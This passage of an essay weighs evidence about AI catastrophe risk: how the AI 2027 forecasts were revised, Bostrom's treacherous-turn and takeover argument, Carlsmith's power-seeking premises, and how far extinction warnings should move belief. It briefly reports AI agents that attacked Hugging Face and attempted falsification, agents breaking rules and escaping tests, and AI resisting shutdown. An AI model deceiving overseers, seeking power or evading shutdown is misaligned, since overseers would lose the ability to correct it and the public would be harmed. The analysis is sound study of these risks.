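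By November 2025 Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though." In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus also wrote that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term. Kokotajlo's revision doesn't support that last claim, because someone who puts even odds on AGI by about 2030 still thinks there is a substantial chance of it before January 2029.

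The press also exaggerated the delay. 2027 was the year the forecasters thought most likely, which is different from the *median*, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. A forecaster can give 2027 a probability of 12%, more than any other single year, and still not reach 50% until the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median. The medians themselves moved like this:

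| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Median of his co-author Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasters contributed to the confusion by putting a year in the title that was earlier than either man's median, and they added a prominent note about this only in November 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also says they chose to write a detailed story even though a vague one would have been more likely to come true. Marcus had objected at the time that the future would very probably not go as the scenario described. He was correct, but the same is true of any story this detailed, including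 a reassuring one.

### Sixty-five per cent

The scenario was at least detailed enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own numbers for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The forecasters also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research.

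The forecasters were grading their own work, and some of their choices affected the result. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%. They chose to average by category, which gave a less flattering figure. Their reason was sensible, since nearly half the predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result.

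A slower pace implies later dates. The scenario appeared 21 months before the start of 2027, when its takeoff begins, and 33 months before the end of that year, when the takeoff finishes.

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, and 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months

At 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, counting from April 2025, the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75% of the pace, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the 65% dates back by another six to twelve months. With or without that delay, a world moving at two-thirds of the speed of *AI 2027* reaches the same outcome a year or two later. That is good news for anyone who fears the outcome, because it gives them more time to prepare, but it doesn't show that the outcome won't happen.

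### The dates move back

In 2026 the predicted dates moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because progress on METR's measure had been faster. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and, based on judgement rather than measurement, cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

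The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

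Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives good evidence on the other side, using data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does in their own offices. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and the tasks that AI completes there are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, and Naam has hardly any data from that company, which has not published comparable figures. Both could be right about the companies they cover. METR's estimate also has a wide range and depends partly on a guess, so it is a weak basis for moving a forecast by years.

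The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecast moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027. This is a more useful response than Marcus's in 2025 or the opposite one now, because a median that moved from 2028 to 2030 and back within two years is a poor basis for policy.

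### Not by this date, or not at all

"AGI will not arrive by 2027" and "AGI will not arrive" are different claims, but a missed date can still be evidence for the second. How strong it is depends on how much of the forecaster's probability lay before the date. Suppose *h* is the probability that the event ever happens, and *s* is the share of that probability that falls before the date. If the date passes quietly, then

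probability that it still happens = h(1 − s) ÷ (1 − hs)

For a forecaster who starts with an 80% probability that the event happens at some point:

| Share of the probability before the date | Probability of the event after the date passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |

The third forecaster thought the event would almost certainly happen by the predicted date if it happened at all, perhaps because his argument implied that it had to happen quickly. Now that the date has passed without it, he should mostly stop believing that it will happen. The first forecaster always expected a long wait, so he has learned almost nothing from the missed date.

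When a method repeatedly predicts dates that turn out to be wrong, there is also reason to discard the method. The probability then depends on the forecaster's other evidence, and it may be high or low.

None of this has yet happened to *AI 2027*, because 2027 has not begun. But a post from the *AI 2027* team gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Moving so much probability into 2027 means that a quiet year would count for more as evidence. Suppose a forecaster at the top of that range is also 95% sure that such an AI will arrive eventually (the post gives no figure for this). After a quiet year, her probability that it ever arrives should fall to (0.95 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or 86%. She would still expect it, but she should have much less faith in extrapolations from a few months of acceleration.

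The one exception is a deliberate slowdown, which the forecast assumes won't happen but Lifland and colleagues are calling for. If developers do slow down, an uneventful 2027 will show very little about whether the forecast was right, and its critics and defenders will probably both cite that year as evidence for their side.

### The jump in *Superintelligence*

The argument Sacks was attacking is much older than GPT-5. Nick Bostrom gave its fullest early version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that AI would probably jump suddenly from modest ability to superintelligence, and that people would probably fail to give it the right goals.

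The jump supported several other steps in the argument. It would let a single system get far enough ahead of all the others to take control of the world. It would rule out trial and error, since there would be no series of slightly weaker systems to learn from. It would also make a *treacherous turn* more plausible, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and drops the pretence once nobody can stop it. If abilities grow gradually, we should instead see weaker systems try to deceive people and get caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 look more like the gradual case, since they left records of their attempts at falsification.

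In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, a researcher who had been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced how the argument had changed since. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers who take AI risk seriously, no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They thought that if companies spread AI through the economy before anyone has solved the problem of its goals, human values could gradually lose their influence over what happens. On this view, the risk depends on how AI compares with people, whether or not one AI is far ahead of the others. Other writers turned to risks that require neither a sudden jump nor misplaced goals, such as misuse, wars between great powers, and competition that wears away what people value.

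These newer arguments drop the sudden jump, so they need another reason why nobody would fix the faults of early systems while those systems are weak and the faults are visible. One answer is that visible faults can be hard to fix, and that companies may deploy a system with somewhat wrong goals anyway if it is useful enough. That seems plausible after the events of 2026, but it is a claim about how companies behave, and it is much less dramatic than Bostrom's.

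### When a conclusion outlives its premises

If people still believe in the danger after giving up their main reason for it, readers may suspect that the reason never mattered to them and that they went looking for another. Adamczewski gave some support to this suspicion when he found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on the problem.

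The more charitable reading is that researchers dropped a weak premise and kept the parts of the argument that did not need it, as they do in any field. The conclusion changed along with the premises, whereas a motivated reasoner would have kept it. Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe was the likely outcome, while Christiano and Grace did not seem committed to calling the harm existential at all, and the scenarios in the misuse and war arguments rarely end in extinction. The field had also grown. Some people already feared mainly misuse in 2010, and by 2019 more of them worked alongside people who had read Bostrom, so the average argument could change without anyone changing their mind.

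A change of pathway is fair if people had described the new route before the old one failed. The gradual argument passes this test against Sacks because it was in print six years before GPT-5. His post refuted, at most, a version of the danger that many of his opponents had stopped defending. But some still defended it, and since November 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters have been more confident of a sudden takeoff than they were at publication.

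### Six steps to five per cent

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021) is the clearest example of the argument without a sudden takeoff. Carlsmith, a philosopher, puts less weight than earlier writers on a rapid rise in AI's abilities, on self-improvement and on one actor dominating the world. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

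| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed version that people will want to deploy | 40% | 21% |
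| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An argument like this is *conjunctive*, meaning that every premise has to be true. Halving any of the six probabilities halves the result, to about 2.6%, and refuting any premise reduces this argument's estimate to zero. Most of the disputes of 2025 concerned claims that are not among the six, so refuting those claims does not change the estimate. Whether OpenAI handled a launch well, and whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2032, make almost no difference to an estimate that runs to 2070.

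Sudden takeoff is a harder case because it is not one of the six premises but could affect some of them. Suppose Carlsmith had reached his 40% for the fifth premise by assuming a 25% chance of a sudden takeoff, with a 70% chance that humanity would lose control if it happened and a 30% chance if it didn't (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40). This breakdown is invented. If Sacks then persuaded him that there will be no sudden takeoff, the fifth premise would drop to 30% and the final result to 3.9%, so he should be somewhat less worried but still far from reassured.

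Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the jump similarly in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments. They discuss power-seeking and runaway improvement as two arguments, and the second gives only one reason to think that AI could win a struggle for power. AI could also win through large numbers of cheap copies working together, or people might hand over control voluntarily because the systems are useful.

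Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. To produce this change, the probabilities of five of the six premises would only have to rise by about 15% each, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%. Few people can tell whether they are 40% or 46% confident in a claim. Small decreases would likewise lower the estimate a lot, so the chain of premises is better for showing where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

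Bales and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad among those who doubt that the risk is even as high as Carlsmith estimated. Thorstad argues that although power would help an AI with almost any goal, it does not follow that an AI will pursue power, still less that it will do so until it has disempowered everyone. Bales and colleagues also report a related objection, that the goals that matter are those developers will actually give their systems, which may not be typical of goals in general. If Thorstad is right, the third, fourth and fifth premises all become less likely. Cutting each to a quarter of Carlsmith's figure would reduce his overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.08%, which would weaken the argument far more than any failed date prediction or disappointing model could.

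### Several routes, or several ways out

Carlsmith estimated the risk from one pathway. When any of several pathways would be enough, the argument is *disjunctive*, and if the pathways are independent their probabilities combine as those for deepfakes and chatbots did:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If we combine Carlsmith's 5.1% with an invented 3% for a second, independent pathway, the total risk is 7.9%. Refuting his whole argument would leave 3%. But pathways are seldom fully independent. If both require AI that beats the best humans, evidence that nobody can build such AI would remove both. A real stall in progress after GPT-5 would therefore have mattered much more than the clustering of models, and the people in Washington who thought they saw a stall were at least considering the right kind of evidence.

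Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk the other way round, starting from the ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough, people ban it, people give it good goals, or people reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the previous ones failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

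Carlsmith's chain underestimates the total risk because it leaves out other routes to disaster. A list of survival stories may overestimate it by leaving out other ways to survive, as the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that their list covers most of the plausible ways. Disproving a step in Carlsmith's chain lowers the estimated risk, while disproving a survival story, such as "progress is gradual, so we will have time to correct mistakes", raises it.

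### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these figures assume that the argument has the right shape. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability has really given the probability *if* his argument is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

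Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their calculation is seriously flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times larger than the figure the physicists calculated.

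The formula also shows what happens when somebody refutes an alarming argument. Let A be the claim that Bostrom's argument from a sudden jump is sound. A reader gives it a 30% chance, and thinks catastrophe has a probability of 50% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.185

If Sacks convinces her completely that the argument is unsound, the first term disappears and her estimate falls from 18.5% to 5%. A second reader agrees with her other figures but puts the risk without a sudden jump at 0.1%, so the same refutation lowers his estimate from 15.1% to 0.1%. Both have responded correctly, but she still thinks AI is among the greatest dangers in the world, while he can reasonably stop thinking about it.

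Refuting A therefore settles less than it seems to, because the remaining risk is P(X | not A), the probability of X for reasons other than A. People rarely state that figure before the refutation, and someone who states it only afterwards can choose whatever number lets them keep their earlier view.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran into the same problem in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.12%. The institute asked both groups to look for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best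 they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Weeks of discussion had not moved either group much towards the other. Their estimates were closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

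A participant who expects a specific finding to change her forecast so little should not change it much after a disappointing chatbot or an uneventful year, and most of these participants knew this about themselves in advance. It is less reassuring that this was true of both the concerned and the sceptics. Twenty-two volunteers are too few to represent either camp, and they made their forecasts in 2023, before anyone had seen agents break out of a test. But if their answers are typical, neither side has named many results before 2030 that would show it was wrong.

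## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the charge of habitual exaggeration

In September 2026, two posts on X warning of extinction from AI reached tens of millions of people. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what its makers intend, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

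Neither man thought existing models could do this. Hubinger called the risk from them low, and Coxon told CNN "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both feared what AI might become once it could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

The posts claimed both that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone and that it could, and much of the coverage didn't separate the two claims. Coxon was well placed to report the first. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported him, writing that more senior employees tend to be more worried (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* has the post). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*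 notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways of pacing automated AI development. So the fear is real and fairly common. Whether it is justified depends on how much these people's opinion is worth.

### Criti-hype

Critics thought the warnings were worth little. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had made much the same claims years earlier. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, doubted that the industry could be trusted to say where its own technology is heading. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that the people giving the warnings were sincere but argued that a decade of such talk had mainly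 made the AI companies richer. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, was the bluntest about Coxon: "Evidence to back up the claim? None."

Several of them used, or could have used, the term *criti-hype*, coined by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes its definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". One example, which Belshaw takes from the writer Cory Doctorow, is Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray", the inflated claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who attacks Meta for having this power helps advertise it. Similarly, someone who warns that a company's next model could end the human race also tells investors that the model will be extraordinarily capable.

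Criti-hype can be sincere. Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks their belief helps the companies because it lets conscientious people conclude that they must build the technology before worse people do. Coxon's insistence that the fear is genuine therefore doesn't rebut Seymour's argument.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the extinction story depends on treating a convenient way of describing behaviour as a real cause that can produce further goals. Whether models have goals is a serious philosophical question, but much of the practical worry doesn't depend on the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took intermediate steps that nobody had assigned them, whether or not they had internal goals.

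Most of these critics did not claim that AI is safe. Ball lists disinformation, lost jobs and attacks on essential internet services among the real dangers, and thinks AI might even help someone build a bioweapon. Jones calls the threat from rogue AI "very real" and complains that exaggeration dilutes it.

### What a motive does to a warning

Alex Kantrowitz, in Big Technology, thought the marketing theory got the incentives backwards. Politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure", he wrote. He saw a motive for the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but said this doesn't invalidate their claims. Marcus sees venture capitalists adding billions after every warning, but investors had many other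 reasons to invest in AI in those years. Nobody seems to have measured whether the companies gain or lose overall.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that executives' schemes "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". They add that people with no corporate interest, themselves included, were giving these warnings before the companies existed. They also point out that Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but did not list that threat when he testified to Congress in 2023. If he was using extinction as a sales pitch, he might have been expected to mention it then, although executives may say different things to investors and to people who can regulate them.

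They are right about arguments, which anyone can examine without trusting the person who made them. But Hubinger's post gave a number and no derivation, so a reader who adopts it is relying on Hubinger's testimony. Motives do matter for testimony, and Bayes' rule shows how much.

Let the hypothesis be that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and suppose that a witness would warn of it with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, the same as for the drone story, so a reader who starts at 20% again moves to 43%. Now suppose she learns that the witness would have warned with probability 0.9 either way, perhaps because his career depends on it. The ratio is 1, and she should go back to 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

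| Witness | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually warns only of real risks | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Warns too readily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Warns mostly when there is no risk | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 8% |

A warning from a completely discredited witness should therefore leave the reader's estimate at 20%. She would have reason to lower it only if she thought he was *more* likely to warn when the risk is imaginary than when it is real, as someone would be if he were paid to raise false alarms and keep quiet about real dangers. Critics who call extinction talk a distraction from other harms are not accusing anyone of that.

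Seymour and Kantrowitz in effect disagree about how likely a warning would be if there were no risk. If warnings are good for business, that likelihood is higher and the testimony is weaker evidence of risk. If warnings invite regulators and frighten off shareholders, the likelihood is lower.

A sincere warning can still be weak evidence. People who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it, so a safety team would contain many worried people whether or not they were right to worry. But Hubinger's team tests Anthropic's models, and that work could have given him reasons to worry less. His opinion is probably some evidence of the risk, with a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but it is far from proof.

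A reader also should not multiply the witnesses' likelihood ratios as if the witnesses were independent. Three independent witnesses with a ratio of 3 each would raise her estimate from 20% to 87%, but Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company and presumably read the same internal reports. If the second and third are only repeating reasons the first already had, the three together provide little more evidence than one.

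### Wrong before

Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* as saying that the predictions of "doomers" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Jones's list of failures includes Bill Gates on the end of spam, Zuckerberg on life in the metaverse and Elon Musk on people walking on Mars. Those were promises rather than warnings. They show that technology executives overrate what technology will soon do, which is relevant to a warning that assumes rapid progress. They are not evidence about Coxon and Hubinger, who did not make those promises and whose own deadlines are 2030 and 2036.

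The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts several steps in Carlsmith's chain of premises, has written a long series of posts that examines published estimates of catastrophic risk one at a time. This is much better than a list of embarrassing quotations. By the time of *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), he had examined estimates for climate change, AI and biological threats, and had reached the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100.

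Thorstad finds that the argument for this figure in Ord's book *The Precipice* consists mostly of facts that sceptical experts already accept. Ord describes pathogens escaping from laboratories, but nobody thinks a pandemic like that of 1918 would have a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good. He reports that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists and built huge stockpiles, but doesn't say how far it fell short of producing a useful weapon. Ord also says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Thorstad concludes that "here as so often before" an extraordinary claim came with less than extraordinary evidence.

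That phrase suggests an inductive argument. If every estimate that has been closely examined turns out to be inflated, people should discount the unexamined ones too, including Hubinger's. This is good reasoning in general. A client whose builder has gone over budget on the last five jobs would be foolish to trust the sixth quotation.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the cases were chosen. Thorstad describes the series as looking at "some places where" leading estimates seem exaggerated, so he did not draw them at random. Suppose there are 20 well-known estimates, and compare the view that 90% of them are inflated with the view that half are. If a critic picks three at random, the chance that all three are inflated is about 0.9³, or 73%, on the first view and about 0.5³, or 12.5%, on the second. Finding three inflated estimates would then favour the first view by roughly 6 to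 1. But if the critic reads all 20 and writes about three that look inflated, he would almost certainly find three on either view, so the result would favour neither.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Ord's and Carlsmith's cases for high risk are among the most careful and most widely cited. A critic who chose them for their prominence has learned something about the prominent cases, even if he suspected in advance what he would find.

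Showing that a number lacks support is also different from showing that it is too high. Much of Thorstad's criticism of Ord is of the first kind, which Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, though earlier posts in the series do give a dozen reasons for expecting the biological risk to be low. A commenter under the post makes two fair objections. The first is that Thorstad asked readers to imagine 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19, when the question was about all natural pandemics, some of which could be far deadlier. The second is that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 can't settle what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

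Suppose the induction succeeds anyway, and the examined estimates prove to be ten times too high on average. Applying that discount to Hubinger's 10% gives 1%, which most people would still find an intolerable chance of everybody dying within ten years. Lowering it to a figure one can ignore requires further arguments about AI itself.

### Coffee, tobacco and lead

The induction also comes in a looser form that covers all of history. On the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen writes that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, from electric lighting to the internet. (His firm invests in AI, so a reader who discounts Hubinger for his employer should discount Andreessen too.)

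Scott Alexander had lost patience with this argument by the time he met a version about coffee, which once alarmed kings but turned out to be harmless. He replies in Astral Codex Ten that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so examples exist on both sides. Anyone using the past as a guide would have to show that false panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. He adds that a single example does little to persuade a reader. If someone looking for arguments that Russia will win a war reports that it has good tanks, his audience learns only that Russia is ahead in at least one of a hundred respects, which they could have guessed.

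But Alexander's own examples are just as hand-picked. He remembers tobacco and lead because they killed people, while nobody similarly remembers the thousands of products that rightly worried no one. His list refutes the claim that worries always come to nothing, but it doesn't supply the missing rate, and he doesn't claim that it does. He also admits that he once liked an equally weak argument from his own side, about the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it.

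Even an honest count of failed warnings could mislead, because a successful warning can look exactly like a mistaken one. Programmers spent years repairing old software before 1 January 2000, and because the night passed quietly, many people remember the danger as a false alarm. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any living audience would find that all such predictions had failed. That record therefore counts for less than it seems to. This reasoning doesn't apply to lesser disasters, because survivors could record a correct prediction.

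In October Alexander turned the charge of past mistakes on a sceptic, the psychologist Steven Pinker. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* lists occasions from 2019 onwards when Pinker doubted that language models would get much better, shortly before they did. The same rules apply to Pinker's record. Alexander looked for his mistakes and not his successes, so the list may not be representative. If it is, readers should stop relying on Pinker's forecasts of progress, but their failure is not evidence that progress will be fast, and it doesn't affect his other arguments.

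### When a weak case counts against the risk

So far, bad arguments and bad witnesses have only failed to raise the estimate. In one situation they should lower it, as the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford explain in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They study arguments that textbooks call fallacies and ask how probable each one makes its conclusion. One is the *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the other way round. "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" is a hopeless argument, but "This drug is safe because tests have found no side effects" has the same form and can be quite good, because a proper test of a dangerous drug would probably have found some. Ordinary people recognise this and find the argument more convincing after fifty experiments than after one.

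For AI, the question is how likely a search would be to find strong evidence if the risk were real. Suppose a diligent search would find it 80% of the time if the risk is real, and would find equally impressive evidence 10% of the time if it isn't. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, so the reader who started at 20% should fall to about 5%. If a careless search would find it only 15% of the time when the risk is real, with the same 10% chance when it isn't, the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.9 and she should fall only to 19%.

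So Jones's "None" matters little as a remark about a thread on X, because nobody looks for evidence in a resignation announcement. As a claim that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, it was too strong. Anthropic had reported early signs in August that its research might be accelerating, and METR's rough estimate in November also suggested this.

Marcus has a better claim to the exception. He turned to the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, which he considers the best attempt at describing how AI would wipe people out, and found its account of how that would happen "weak". Few people have had more time or motivation to make the case than those two. A reader of a job reference reasons the same way. If a professor who knows a student well and wants to help him can say only that he is polite and punctual, the reader infers that the professor had nothing better to say. Adam Harris, Adam Corner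 and Hahn worked out the probabilities of such faint praise in a 2013 paper.

The inference fails if the writer had some other reason for saying so little. Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that nobody can foresee the moves of a much cleverer opponent, so even a true account of the danger would be vague about the ending. That is reasonable, but if we should expect vagueness whether or not the risk is real, then no scenario they write, however vivid, can be much evidence for extinction either. Thorstad complains that he had a hard time getting people to tell him what the biological threat is. This may be because some biosecurity researchers withhold the details on purpose, and the more they withhold, the less a thin public case proves.

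Thorstad's series arguably does more damage through this exception than through the induction, because he examined Ord's support for the number and found little. With AI, the exception applies to some steps more than others. In 2026 there was strong evidence of agents breaking rules, coordinating against instructions and attacking real companies. After many years of trying to support the step from there to human extinction, people still have only stories and general arguments. A reader who had expected something better by now should lower her estimate of the risk of extinction, but has no reason to lower her estimate of the risk that agents get out of control.

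### What people do after false alarms

People may stop listening to warnings, regardless of what the evidence warrants. Weather services have worried about this for decades, because roughly three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of earlier warnings that had been false was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for other differences. The obvious explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, but the study did not observe what people did.

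Survey results are less clear. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents didn't know the rate, and thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to take shelter. But these were people's own reports of their behaviour, and an earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found less protective action in counties with more false alarms.

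In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with a heavy penalty if untreated roads froze. People whose adviser raised more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. But the effect was modest, and a small cut in false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of frost did more to improve their decisions.

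Together, these studies make it plausible that false alarms reduce trust somewhat and, in tornadoes, lead to some deaths. They give Jones good reason to resent exaggeration, but they don't show that people are right to stop listening to warnings. Suppose the chance of a tornado in a given area during a given half-hour is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure) and rises to 1 in 4 after a warning. The odds have gone from 1:9,999 to 1:3, a likelihood ratio of more than 3,000. A siren that is wrong three times out of four is therefore still strong evidence of a tornado, and a family that ignores it because of last month's false alarm is making a mistake.

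Nobody can make this calculation for extinction warnings. The siren's ratio comes from thousands of warnings that people could check, some of them followed by tornadoes, whereas those who warn about superintelligence have no confirmed hits and few dated misses. A forecaster's 10% chance of frost rests on a long record of nights when frost came about one time in ten. Hubinger's probability has no such record behind it, so LeClerc and Joslyn's result does not clearly favour him. Kantrowitz calls the extinction figures guesswork, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where on earth they come from. The public can learn little from Hubinger's number except how worried he is, though it expresses that more precisely than "might" would have done.
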